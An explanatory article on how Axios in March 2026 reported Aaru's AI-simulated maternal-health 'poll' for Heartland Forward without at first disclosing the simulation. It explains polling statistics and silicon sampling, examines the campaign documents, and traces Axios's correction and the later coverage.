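# The 2026 Axios maternal health story and the AI-simulated poll behind it

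## How a poll of people differs from a simulated poll

On 19 March 2026 the American news site Axios reported in *Olivia Walton* (2026), a short article about maternal health, that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru, a New York start-up, had produced the finding for the think tank Heartland Forward by simulating the answers with AI, and had asked no people. Axios at first left out that the answers were simulated. It later added a clause calling Aaru an AI simulation firm and an editor's note recording the change.

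Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), the results sheet behind the story, contrasts "traditional polling" with Aaru's approach of "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". Whether such a simulation should be called a poll depends on how an ordinary poll uses the answers of a thousand people to estimate the views of a whole country.

### Asking people

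A poll measures the opinions of a population, such as all adults in the United States, by questioning a sample of people chosen to represent it. Scott Keeter of the Pew Research Center explains that pollsters put a questionnaire to the sample by phone, post or web, and ask everyone the same questions in the same words because wording affects answers (Keeter, in *Public Opinion Polling Basics*). In a 1994 poll, 55% of respondents agreed that "the best way to ensure peace is through military strength". When another poll offered good diplomacy as the alternative, only 36% chose strength.

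Much depends on how people get into the sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Pew Research Center, according to its *Q&A*, picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, and nobody can volunteer. In an opt-in survey, people sign up online, often for a small reward, and the pollster cannot know what chance any given adult had of taking part.

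For a July 2026 poll, for example, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, drew people at random from a standing panel that NORC had recruited from randomly selected households. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), 1,165 of them completed the survey, nearly all on the web. The centre then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population on age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. If 60% of adults have no degree but only 50% of respondents lack one, each respondent without a degree counts as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. The correction works only for traits the pollster knows about, and it assumes that within each group the people who answered think like the people who did not.

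Even a perfect random sample will differ somewhat from the population, by the luck of the draw. The margin of error is the range within which a result from a random sample would usually fall by chance alone, where "usually" means 95 times in 100. For a percentage, the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of respondents giving the answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, and that is the figure pollsters normally publish. With 1,165 respondents it comes to 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC reported 3.7, because weighting lets some answers count for more than others and so makes the result less stable; by the formula, 3.7 points is the margin of a simple random sample of about 700. Since n sits under a square root, a pollster must question four times as many people to halve the margin. Small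 groups therefore fare badly. In a poll of 1,000 adults that includes 200 Hispanic respondents, the result for those 200 carries a margin of 6.9 points, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association.

The margin-of-error formula covers only random sampling error. It leaves out errors from people missing from the address list, refusals, misleading questions and untrue answers. It also applies only to probability samples. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at Pew, argues that the published margin is usually too small for these reasons (Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*). She cites AAPOR's review of the 2020 election polls, in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin. That comparison is a little harsh because the review measured errors in one candidate's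 lead over the other, which changes by two points when one point of support switches sides. Chance alone would have put about a third of the polls outside their margins, which is still well below 55%.

Refusals are probably the largest of the hidden errors, and Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated how large they could be. In the summer of 2024 the New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin was 2.8 points. If r is the response rate, and one assumes nothing at all about the people who did not respond, the error in the worst case is

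½ × √( r² / n + (1 − r)² )

which here comes to about 49 points. More interviews shrink the term with n in it and leave the other one untouched. Nobody thinks that the poll was really 49 points out. The calculation does show how heavily a modern poll leans on the assumption that people who hang up resemble people who talk, and defenders of simulation have a fair point when they say that polls contain modelling too.

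The same refusals have made polling slow and expensive. Response rates to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016, and in the spring of 2024 the Times and Siena needed nearly 500,000 calls to interview 4,097 voters. The machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari writes in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, gives $20,000 and four weeks as typical.

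### Asking a language model

Silicon sampling means surveying many simulated respondents instead of a sample of people. A simulated respondent, also called a synthetic respondent or an agent, is an AI language model answering a survey question in the role of a described person. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next.

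In the simplest version the researcher begins by writing a persona, the description that tells the model whose answer to give. The researcher sends the persona to the model together with a survey question and the permitted answers. An invented example:

> You are a 52-year-old white woman. You finished high school, and your household earns between $40,000 and $60,000 a year. You live in a small town in Kentucky. You call yourself a moderate and usually vote Republican. How much do you trust your own doctor to give you sound advice? Choose one: a great deal, a fair amount, not much, not at all, don't know.

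The model might return "a fair amount". A short program stores that reply, swaps in the next persona, such as a 23-year-old Black man who studies in Atlanta, and sends the same question again. After a few thousand rounds, the researcher counts the replies to get the topline, the overall result before any breakdown by group.

G. Elliott Morris, a polling analyst, published his full instructions in a report for the survey firm Verasight (Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*). He took 1,500 real people from a Verasight poll and wrote a persona for each by filling a template with their age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. He told the model to pick one of the listed answers word for word, and he varied the order of the answers, as pollsters do with people. A researcher without such records can instead draw the traits from a group's known makeup, as *AI-generated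 survey data* describes. One persona can also yield several answers, because the model's output is partly random. Tewari explains that a pollster can use varied personas and this randomness together to produce 10,000 responses.

The sum behind the topline makes the difference from a poll easier to see. For any answer,

simulated result = sum over all personas of (share of the population fitting the persona) × (probability that the model gives the answer for that persona)

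The population shares come from a census or survey of real people. The probabilities come from the model, whereas a pollster would learn them by asking people in each group.

A bigger simulated sample is not more informative in the way that a bigger sample of people is. Extra rounds bring the total closer to the model's own long-run average, which may differ from public opinion. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from a website that averages polls, points out that 50,000 simulated respondents add nothing new about what the public thinks compared with 500. The margin-of-error formula gives 0.4 points for a sample of 50,000, but here that figure would describe only the randomness in the model's replies. If the model is ten points wrong about Kentucky, more replies will not correct the error.

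Companies that sell simulated polling do more than this. Some give each agent news to read. Berger, Gong and colleagues describe tools that look up the stories a persona would probably come across, along with local facts such as house prices and past turnout. Prime Radiant, a British opinion research company, grounds its simulated voters in socio-economic data and can update the underlying model daily, as its co-founder told the journalist Alys Key (Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*). Another start-up, Electric Twin, adds its clients' existing data about the audience, puts each question to several models in several wordings, and averages the results. These methods may well improve the probabilities in the sum. Client data can include real people's answers to earlier questions, but in a fully simulated survey no person answers the new one. Some researchers who doubt pure simulation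 think better of hybrid designs, which mix simulated respondents with real ones.

The most elaborate kind of simulated respondent is the digital twin, built from detailed data on one real person. IPS Commons reports in *AI use needs a cautionary pause* that researchers at Stanford University made more than 1,000 of them from two-hour interviews. Each time the researchers asked the model a survey question, they gave it the person's full interview transcript, which is far more detailed than a line about age and income. The interviews take some 2,000 hours of people's time, which offsets part of the savings from simulating a poll.

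### Where the method came from

The name and the basic method come from *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and five colleagues. They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Their paper became the standard reference for the field. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) counted more than 1,300 citations of it.

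The best-known of its three experiments concerned voting. Argyle and colleagues used participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. For each participant, they wrote a first-person backstory based on that person's survey answers, covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and a few other things. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability it assigned to each candidate's name. To compare individuals, they counted a probability above 50% for the Republican as a Republican vote.

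| Election | Republican share, real participants | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation between the two sets of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

This is the "90% match" that people remember from the paper. The figures in the last column are tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two underlying tendencies move together when the data record only one of two choices. A value of 0.90 does not mean that the model got nine votes in ten right, and it does not guarantee an accurate overall vote share. The correlation was highest in 2020, when GPT-3 put Donald Trump's share six points too high, about twice the margin of error of a 1,000-person poll. The model was good at telling likely Republicans from likely Democrats but worse at estimating how many of each there were. The 2020 election was also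 the only one of the three held after the model's training text ended, in 2019.

The backstories also included each person's party, which largely predicts a voter's answer. Agreement broke down for pure independents, who lean towards neither party, and was worst in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reasonably point out that these voters are hard for anyone to predict, but the model also lacked the most useful predictor for them, a party preference.

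The other two experiments went beyond predicting votes. In one, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, and 2,873 human judges tried to tell its lists from those of real people. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by people. In the other, the researchers gave the model eleven of a person's survey answers and had it supply the twelfth. The links between answers were about as strong as in the human data, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argyle and colleagues called this resemblance "algorithmic fidelity". They claimed it only for groups, not individuals, and said researchers must establish it for each model and subject before relying on the results. Much of the use they had in mind was trying out questions and hunches cheaply (the word-list experiment cost them $29) before paying for human respondents.

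Later tests were less favourable. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's averages were close to those of the election survey, but its answers varied too little for reliable statistical inference. A review of 25 studies cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found the evidence mixed.

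## What Heartland Forward released in March 2026

On the day of the Axios story, Heartland Forward published a press release and the "Maternal Health Poll" results sheet. Both documents accompanied a plan to halve the rate at which American women die from pregnancy and childbirth. In them, Heartland Forward reported Aaru's figures and gave its own account of how Aaru produced them.

### The campaign

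Heartland Forward is a non-profit based in Bentonville, Arkansas, the home of Walmart. Members of the Walton family, whose fortune comes from the retailer, led its creation. It calls itself a "think and do" tank, meaning that it lobbies and runs programmes as well as doing research. It said its original purpose was economic renewal in 20 states in the middle of the country. In 2025 it set up a Maternal and Child Health Center for Policy and Practice, with Walmart and two health foundations as partners (Heartland Forward, 2025).

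Olivia Walton founded the centre. She runs an investment firm, Ingeborg Investments, and is married to Tom Walton, a grandson of Walmart's founder. She was a business correspondent for NBC News and an anchor for Bloomberg Television, according to her biography at Crystal Bridges, the art museum she chairs.

Heartland Forward's *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America* (2026) aims to halve US maternal mortality in five years. In 2023 there were 18.6 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, compared with an average of 7.5 from 1982 to 1996. Heartland Forward wants better care before birth, more support afterwards (about 65% of the deaths come after childbirth) and payment rules that reward prevention. Much of this is up to the states, which set many of the rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For instance, Heartland Forward asks states to cover pregnant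 women while officials process their Medicaid applications. Otherwise, coverage can take up to 20 weeks to begin.

Heartland Forward used the Aaru figures to persuade governors and legislators that the public wants action, and to work out whom the public will listen to. In the press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), Walton said the research had shown that "Americans in every region of the country support the need to act". Under the heading "Trust demands local, clinical messengers", Heartland Forward added that two-thirds preferred state-based initiatives, and that health professionals were the only kind of messenger with majority trust everywhere. Walton told Axios that "a national effort would be less well received" and described her own as "a state roadmap that attempts to leverage trusted stakeholders".

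The plan's medical and economic arguments come from death records, clinical studies and earlier research, and the Aaru figures appear nowhere in it. For a figure on public support for paid leave, Heartland Forward cited the polling project Navigator Research. The simulated answers supported a state-led strategy that Heartland Forward had probably already chosen, since the plan builds on a playbook that the National Governors Association published in 2023.

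Walton launched the campaign on national television on 10 May 2026, Mother's Day, alongside the governors of Maryland and Arkansas. Two days later the US Department of Health and Human Services announced an agreement to exchange information and work with Heartland Forward. In September the Waltons pledged $100 million over five years, as DeMillo (2026) reported in *Olivia and Tom Walton pledge $100M for national campaign*.

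### The results

The main national figures in the results sheet, with one on personal experience, were these:

| Finding | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Maternal mortality is a serious problem in the US | 88% |
| Understand that the US has a higher rate than peer nations | 43.6% |
| "Deeply familiar" with maternal mortality | 21.7% |
| Support more federal funding to reduce it | 78.8% |
| Support longer Medicaid coverage after birth | 75.7% |
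| Support paid maternity leave from employers | 79.2% |
| Would feel more confident if the parties tackled it together | 60.1% |
| Trust physicians | 52.6% |
| Trust nurses | 52.1% |
| They or someone close to them had complications | nearly 60% |

Heartland Forward also reported large differences between groups. It found that 51.1% of Black respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8% of white respondents, and that the share was 14.9 points higher among women than men. More than two in five respondents in the Northeast and on the West Coast called the problem "extremely serious", compared with about one in four in Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas. Rural respondents were less aware of the crisis, but 67.7% had some experience of complications, over 11 points more than everyone else.

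The trust figures, which Axios picked up, are the hardest to interpret. In the sheet they concern "messengers", so the question was presumably whom people would believe about maternal health. The Axios story refers to people's *own* doctors and nurses, whom neither document mentions. The meaning of the 52.6% figure for physicians also depends on how the question offered its answers. If respondents ticked every messenger they trusted from a list, it could mean that physicians were the clear favourite. If they rated each messenger separately, it would mean that nearly half did not say they trusted physicians, a fairly weak result for a campaign that plans to rely on them.

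Heartland Forward also reported that physicians and nurses had majority trust in every audience. With overall figures so close to half, this leaves the groups little room to differ. Men and women each make up about half the population, so if both are above 50% and the average is 52.6%, they can be no more than about five points apart. Americans may trust physicians that evenly, but a poll of people would rarely show a majority in every group. If true trust were 52.6% in each of fifteen groups and a pollster questioned 200 people in each, chance alone would put three or four of the groups below half. A simulation with thousands of replies per group has much less of this noise, so it is more likely to show a majority in every audience, whether or not the model is right about those audiences.

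Some of the boldest statements in the release have no published figures to support them. Heartland Forward announced a "massive, bipartisan groundswell" and wrote that support held "across political lines", but neither the release nor the results sheet includes results for Republicans or Democrats, and party is not among the traits that defined the groups. The 60.1% who would feel more confident in a bipartisan effort do not establish bipartisan support, since people can want the parties to cooperate on something about which the parties disagree. Heartland Forward also wrote that two-thirds prefer state-based initiatives, a preference central to the campaign's strategy, but the results sheet does not include that finding. The sheet's results on specific policies do not measure this preference either, because someone can support federal funding and still want the state to spend the money.

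The documents also describe the fifteen groups differently. According to the sheet, the three policies had strong support in "all 15 geographies tested". The release calls the fifteen "distinct audience segments" defined by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education. If the release is right, some of the "geographies" were groups such as women or the uninsured, and the claim of support in every region is based on fewer than fifteen places.

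### Simulated answers in the language of a survey

Throughout both documents, Heartland Forward described the results as if they came from a survey of people. It wrote that "Americans" viewed maternal mortality as a serious problem and that "respondents" wanted a bipartisan approach. Even in the release's method note, it described Aaru as "surveying general-population adults across the United States". On a web page introducing the results, Heartland Forward called them "a new national poll" and did not mention simulation. Axios also referred to the 88% as "Americans" in *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), published on 31 March.

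Pollsters often write "Americans think" when they mean that a sample of Americans said so, and readers understand the shorthand. Here the shorthand also presents a model's predictions as people's answers, a distinction few readers in March 2026 would have known to make.

Describing simulated respondents as real people is most misleading for the figure on complications. In the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents "report that they or someone close to them" had been through complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The release called these respondents "Americans", and Heartland Forward concluded that the crisis "touches communities nationwide". Simulated respondents have no pregnancies or relatives of their own, so the figure shows only how often a model answered yes when simulating people of various descriptions.

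There is a decent case for predicting opinions this way, because opinions on public spending tend to vary with party, age and place. Those traits are much weaker predictors of whether a particular woman had dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. A model might still get the national share about right by drawing on medical statistics in its training text, but then the evidence would be those statistics, and the simulation would add nothing to them. The words "someone close to them" make even that difficult, because the answer depends on how many people respondents count as close and what they regard as a complication. Aaru's "behavioral data" may have included health records or survey answers on pregnancy, but neither document mentions any.

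Heartland Forward also reported that more than 86% of those with direct or close experience supported policy action, but both the experience and the support were simulated. It used the 67.7% figure for rural respondents to say that rural communities were "more directly affected" by the crisis. That may well be true, and Heartland Forward separately reports in the release that rural maternal mortality is twice the urban rate, but the simulated answers cannot establish it. Researchers can instead ask people who have had such experiences. In March 2025, the AAMC Center for Health Justice, part of the Association of American Medical Colleges, had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 660 adults who had given birth about their trust in their health care team and bad experiences during labour and delivery.

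One poll question was whether the United States has a higher maternal death rate than similar countries. A language model can very probably answer that correctly, so to produce the 43.6% awareness figure, it has to predict which of the people it is simulating would not know. Heartland Forward called it a "dangerous irony" that regions with the most deaths had the least awareness, and recommended campaigns to inform the public. A state health department that spent money on this basis would be relying on a model's predictions of what people in Arkansas know.

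### What the documents disclosed

Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation at the end of both the release and the sheet. The release's "About the Research" section named Aaru and described "a large-scale simulation-based polling methodology". It also mentioned the fifteen segments and extra samples in nine Southern states with some of the highest maternal death rates. The sheet explained that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals. A reporter who read either document to the end had enough information to ask whether anyone had been interviewed.

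A less careful reader could easily have missed it. The term "AI" appears in neither document, and pollsters have long used "simulation" for other things, such as running an election forecast thousands of times based on real polls. The sheet's explanation is also confusing. Heartland Forward wrote that traditional polling samples "a small dataset" and that Aaru's method is to "expand that dataset dramatically", which sounds as if Aaru had started with a small survey of people and enlarged it.

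The term for the extra samples in the South also comes from polling. Pollsters who oversample a small state interview more of its residents than its share of the population would justify, so that they can report a separate result for it. Aaru interviewed nobody in those nine states, so its extra samples must have been extra personas.

Heartland Forward did not say how many respondents were simulated beyond "thousands", name the language model, or publish the instructions Aaru gave it. Without these details, nobody else can repeat the exercise or find out whether another model would have put trust in physicians at 60% or 45%. Heartland Forward also did not publish the questions and answer options. One line of the sheet reports the share "extremely concerned" about maternal mortality and another reports the share calling it "extremely serious", but readers cannot tell whether these were one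 question or two. Heartland Forward gave no dates for the simulation and published no comparison with answers from people.

The documents also give no measure of uncertainty. An ordinary margin of error would not have made sense here, but Aaru could have reported how much the results moved when it changed the model or the wording. The sheet gives figures to a tenth of a point, such as 43.6% and 52.1%. A pollster would need a random sample of nearly a million people for a margin of error that small. The decimals may just be formatting, but they make the results look more exact than anyone had shown them to be.

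The same campaign published more about its next national poll, which it commissioned in July from KAConsulting, the firm of Republican pollster Kellyanne Conway. Axios' *Poll* (2026) described the basic method in two sentences at the end of its story.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by | Aaru | KAConsulting |
| Answers from | "thousands" of simulated individuals | 1,001 registered voters |
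| Method | "simulation-based polling" | survey using more than one mode of contact |
| Dates | not given | 12–16 July |
| Margin of error | not given | 3 points |

The July survey also has weaknesses. The share of voters who thought maternal health needed to improve rose from 77% to 86% after the pollster told them the number of preventable deaths. But readers can see this in the story and can prefer the first number. In December, Heartland Forward's *85% of Voters in Ten Heartland States Want More State Investment* (2026) gave results for the kind of state action for which the March sheet had no figure.

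In its March sheet, Heartland Forward gave assurances about Aaru's approach instead of these details. It wrote that the approach is not subject to factors like "bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". The last two claims are trivially true, since a program does not get tired and has no interviewer, though web polls have no interviewers either. In survey research, bias means error that pushes results in one direction, and a model with a distorted picture of some group will produce such error. Heartland Forward gave no evidence that Aaru's method avoids it. It also called Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" without citing any tests, and mentioned only that companies had used it to try out new products and film studios had used it to learn what audiences like.

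## What Axios published, corrected and left standing

### The interview of 19 March

Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed Olivia Walton by phone for the launch of Heartland Forward's campaign. Axios published the interview on 19 March as a story on its website and, in a slightly shorter version, in Allen's morning newsletter, Axios AM. Axios (2026) placed it fifth of the newsletter's eight items, just after a chart of Donald Trump's approval rating.

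Most of the piece is Walton's case for the campaign. She said giving birth had been more dangerous for her than for her mother in the 1980s, and she wanted employers to set "the gold standard" for support before and after birth. Only one sentence mentions Aaru. In the newsletter, Allen cited "new findings by Aaru" that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", and added the quotation "Credibility rests on clinical expertise delivered through state-level channels." He did not explain what Aaru was or say that Heartland Forward had commissioned the work.

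Allen gave no percentage and did not use the word "poll" or "survey" in either version. That may help to explain why the method was missing, because Axios describes its methods when it presents something as a poll. On the same day, in Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026), the Walton interview appeared directly above an Axios-Ipsos poll on weight-loss drugs. Axios ended the poll item by explaining that Ipsos had questioned a probability sample of 1,225 adults from 6 to 9 March, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Because the interview mentioned some findings only in passing, perhaps nobody thought to ask for the same details, though this is a guess about how the newsroom works.

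Allen's sentence also turned a finding about which "messengers" people trust on maternal health into one about personal care, because it left out maternal health and referred to people's *own* doctors and nurses. People can easily have one kind of trust without the other. A woman may trust the obstetrician who delivered her baby and have no interest in what physicians as a group think about Medicaid. Another may believe general medical advice about pregnancy but distrust the doctor who ignored her pain. A campaign choosing who should speak for it needs to know which messengers people trust, and trust in one's own doctor is at best a rough guide to that.

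The word "own" suited the piece, in which Allen moved on to employers with the phrase "continuing the close-to-home theme". He may not have introduced it himself, since Walton could have described the finding that way on the phone, or Allen could have been using another document. The quotation about credibility suggests another document, because it appears in neither the press release nor the results sheet. The closest match is Heartland Forward's heading in the sheet, "Trust rests on clinical expertise and local channels". If Allen worked from a briefing paper or an earlier draft, Heartland Forward may have described Aaru differently there, or not at all, so it is unclear whether he had seen the word "simulation" before he published.

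### The updated sentence

Axios later changed the sentence on its website. The sentence now begins "New findings by Aaru, an AI simulation research firm, for Heartland Forward show", followed by the same claim about doctors and nurses. In an editor's note at the end, Axios says the story "has been updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm".

Axios updated the story but did not retract it, and kept the interview, the finding and the quotation about credibility online. It also did not change "own doctors and nurses" to match the results sheet.

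The newsletter is the best evidence of how the web story originally read, because its sentence is nearly identical to the web version apart from the label. The web version also includes the words "for Heartland Forward", which were probably there from the start, since Axios mentioned only the label in its editor's note. If so, web readers knew from the first day who had commissioned the findings, while newsletter readers had to work it out from the rest of the item.

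The new label mentioned AI, which neither of Heartland Forward's own documents does. Axios must have learned what kind of simulation this was from another source, which could have been Aaru, Heartland Forward or a reader who complained. None of the published accounts identifies who alerted Axios.

The date of the change is also uncertain, since Axios did not date its note. It must have added the note by 6 April, when a New York Times essay referred to it. FiftyPlusOne, a poll-averaging website, wrote about the story the week after it appeared and objected that Axios' account "looks like any other poll release". Its writer mentioned no label or note, which suggests that Axios had not yet added them, although the writer could have been working from an earlier reading of the story. Futurism, a technology news site, dated the correction to March, but may have gone by the date of the original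 story. If Futurism's date and the inference from FiftyPlusOne are both right, Axios made the change between about 23 and 31 March.

Axios did not make the same change to the newsletter. A copy of that edition's web page stored on 3 August still has "New findings by Aaru" with no label and no editor's note. Axios could not edit emails it had already sent, but it could have changed the web page. Email readers would have learned about the simulation only if they went back to the web story or if a later edition carried a correction, and none of the accounts of the episode mentions one.

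### The Arkansas story of 31 March

Twelve days after the interview, Axios covered the campaign again in its local edition for Northwest Arkansas, where Heartland Forward is based. The story led that day's local newsletter and also ran on the web (Axios, 2026). The reporter quoted what Walton had told "Axios' Mike Allen", so evidently knew about the first piece. Neither version mentions Aaru or simulation, and a copy of the web version stored on 16 May still had no label or note.

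The omission mattered more in the Arkansas story than in the interview, where Allen had reported one finding, without a number, that few readers would have doubted or acted upon. In the Arkansas story, Axios reported that 88% of Americans recognised maternal mortality as a serious issue, that awareness was lowest in the communities most affected, and that more than two-thirds of people supported three policies. All of these findings came from the simulation. The reporter attributed them with the phrases "the nonprofit says" and "Heartland's data shows", so readers knew which organisation the figures came from but had no way of knowing that a model had produced the answers.

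The same story also reports that Arkansas had the fourth-highest maternal mortality rate in the country in 2018–2022 and the second-highest infant mortality rate in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Those rates are based on records of actual births and deaths, but the 88% looks like the same kind of statistic in the story.

The policies were also in dispute in Arkansas, then the only state that had not extended Medicaid coverage after birth from 60 days to a year. Aaron Pilkington, a Republican state representative, told Axios that he was interested in bringing back a bill in 2027 to extend it. Asked why the state had not made the change, a spokesman for Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders said she was not interested in "duplicative government programs". Either side could use a figure for public support.

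The story also made it unclear which policy the simulated public had supported. The results sheet shows 75.7% support for longer Medicaid coverage after birth, which Arkansas lacks. Heartland Forward called this "Medicaid expansion" in one passage of its press release, and Axios repeated the phrase. In American politics, Medicaid expansion usually means opening the programme to more adults on low incomes, which Arkansas had already done. The Axios story itself mentions the state's expansion programmes as a way for some women to keep their coverage beyond 60 days. Readers in Arkansas could have taken Aaru's figure as support for a policy the state already had.

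A local reporter could easily have missed that the poll was simulated, given where the release mentioned it. Heartland Forward still had the release online in August, with the same description of the method in the same place. But by 31 March Axios had published the interview, and FiftyPlusOne had explained publicly that the respondents were not people. If Axios had already corrected the interview by then, it did not carry the correction over to the Arkansas story.

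### How the news spread

The earliest published account discussed here is FiftyPlusOne's post from the week after the interview. Its writer found the description of Aaru's method at the bottom of Heartland Forward's release and used the case to announce that the site would leave simulated polls out of its averages. The post describes the simulation correctly but Axios' part slightly inaccurately. It opens with "Last week, Axios reported on a new maternal-health survey" and goes straight on to two of the simulated results, the 88% on how serious the problem is and the 43.6% on awareness.

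Neither figure is in the stored web story or the newsletter, though a reader would naturally assume that Axios had printed both. The wording FiftyPlusOne quoted comes from the results sheet. Axios is unlikely to have removed the figures when it updated the story, because the newsletter from the same morning does not have them either and the editor's note mentions no cut. Axios' piece was an interview with one sentence about the findings, but the mistake makes it sound like a full report of a poll. Axios did publish the 88% in its Arkansas story, the week after FiftyPlusOne's post.

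The news reached a much larger audience on 6 April through a guest essay in the New York Times. Weatherby and Recht (2026) opened *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* with the Axios story as an example. Leif Weatherby runs New York University's Digital Theory Lab, and Benjamin Recht teaches engineering and computer science at Berkeley. The essay also circulated under the headline *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, so readers may find two references to the same article. Weatherby and Recht called the Axios story "recent" and gave no date for it in their opening, which is probably why people often place it in April.

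Weatherby and Recht wrote that Axios at first did not mention the simulation, though readers could have discovered it by clicking through the story's links. They described Axios's later changes as "a subsequent editor's note and clarification". The clarification is most likely the clause that Axios inserted into the sentence about Aaru. It could also have been a separate statement, but none of the later articles quotes or describes one.

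They summarised the finding as trust in "their doctors and nurses", much as Allen had, and later writers did the same. People who know the episode only from the coverage will therefore think that Aaru simulated a question about personal care, although nothing in Heartland Forward's published results shows that it did.

Futurism's retelling was the least accurate. In *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, Tangermann quoted the editor's note correctly but wrote that Axios "was forced to issue a bizarre correction for a blog post". The piece was an interview by one of Axios' founders, and there is no evidence that anybody forced the change. Tangermann also wrote that Axios had represented the findings as based on "the feedback of American adults". Allen wrote only of "people", although most readers would have taken that to mean much the same thing.

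His more serious claim is that silicon sampling "tricked" Axios. This would mean that someone concealed the simulation, but Heartland Forward disclosed it, however obscurely, in the documents it published that day. Allen seems to have used another text, which may have contained a misleading description, but nobody has produced such a text. On the available evidence, Axios either missed the disclosure or did not think it worth mentioning.

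Around 11 April, Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the election forecaster Nate Silver, published *AI polls are fake polls*. In it, one of Silver's staff wrote that Axios had reported the finding "without mentioning that the 'people' in that sentence were actually LLMs" (large language models). That is a fair description of the first version. But the article doesn't mention the editor's note, which the Times essay had mentioned five days earlier, so Silver Bulletin's readers could easily have thought that Axios had done nothing about the omission.

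A month later, Key correctly wrote in the New Statesman that the finding "initially went unlabelled". But she called it a "statistic" and a "figure", which it was in the results sheet but not in Axios. She also described Silver's comments on simulated respondents as his "take on the Aaru/Axios debacle". Silver had added those comments to his colleague's article. They were about the value of collecting original data and did not mention Axios.

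Key thought the episode was a "breakthrough moment" that made more people realise organisations were already using simulated respondents in earnest. The coverage gives this some support. Pew Research Center's Q&A on the state of American polling linked to both the Times essay and the Futurism article, and its first question was whether Pew itself did silicon sampling. It is less clear that the Axios story was the cause. Aaru had been selling political simulations since at least 2024, and FiftyPlusOne had found another organisation releasing a poll with AI respondents the same week it wrote about Axios. Critics might well have found a different example if Allen had left out his sentence about Aaru.

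### Later Axios coverage of the campaign

In May, Heartland Forward sponsored an Axios event on health care. Axios (2026) disclosed the sponsorship in its Future of Health Care newsletter of 15 May, which also covered the maternal health campaign. The newsletter's writer said the sponsorship "had nothing to do with me writing about this", and took the figures on maternal deaths from the CDC, using none of Aaru's. In a separate write-up, Axios (2026) marked quotations from Walton and from Heartland Forward's president, Angie Cooper, as "the sponsor's remarks". The event took place almost two months after the Walton interview, and there is no evidence that the sponsorship influenced the interview or its correction.

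Axios covered public opinion on maternal health again in July, reporting the KAConsulting poll for the same campaign. This time Axios named both the pollster and the client and ended with a paragraph headed "Methodology", which gave the sample size, the dates and the margin of error. These are much the same details as in the Axios-Ipsos item of 19 March, though Axios did not explain how KAConsulting found the voters or weighted their answers.

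Nearly eight in ten of those voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who championed maternal health reform, and 13 of the 15 proposals in the poll had at least 80% support. In July, 88% of voters supported more specialist care and telehealth for women with high-risk pregnancies in rural or underserved areas. This result is unrelated to the 88% from March, which was the simulated share who saw maternal mortality as a serious problem.

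The July poll cannot confirm or refute the March results either. Its closest question was whether maternal health in America needed to improve, and 77% of voters said it did. This is 11 points below the simulated figure, but a person can think something needs to improve without calling it a serious problem, or the reverse. KAConsulting also polled registered voters, while Aaru simulated adults in general. A proper test of the simulation would require asking a sample of adults Aaru's own questions, which Heartland Forward has not published.

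In August, Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reported that a little-known firm, Median Strategies, had admitted faking survey results in two prominent election races. One of the polls put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Median presented its numbers as real surveys until it confessed, and then called the whole thing a "short-term social experiment". Heartland Forward, whose poll readers might confuse with Median's, disclosed from the first day that its numbers came from a simulation, even if few people read far enough to find out.

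## Aaru and the case for simulated respondents

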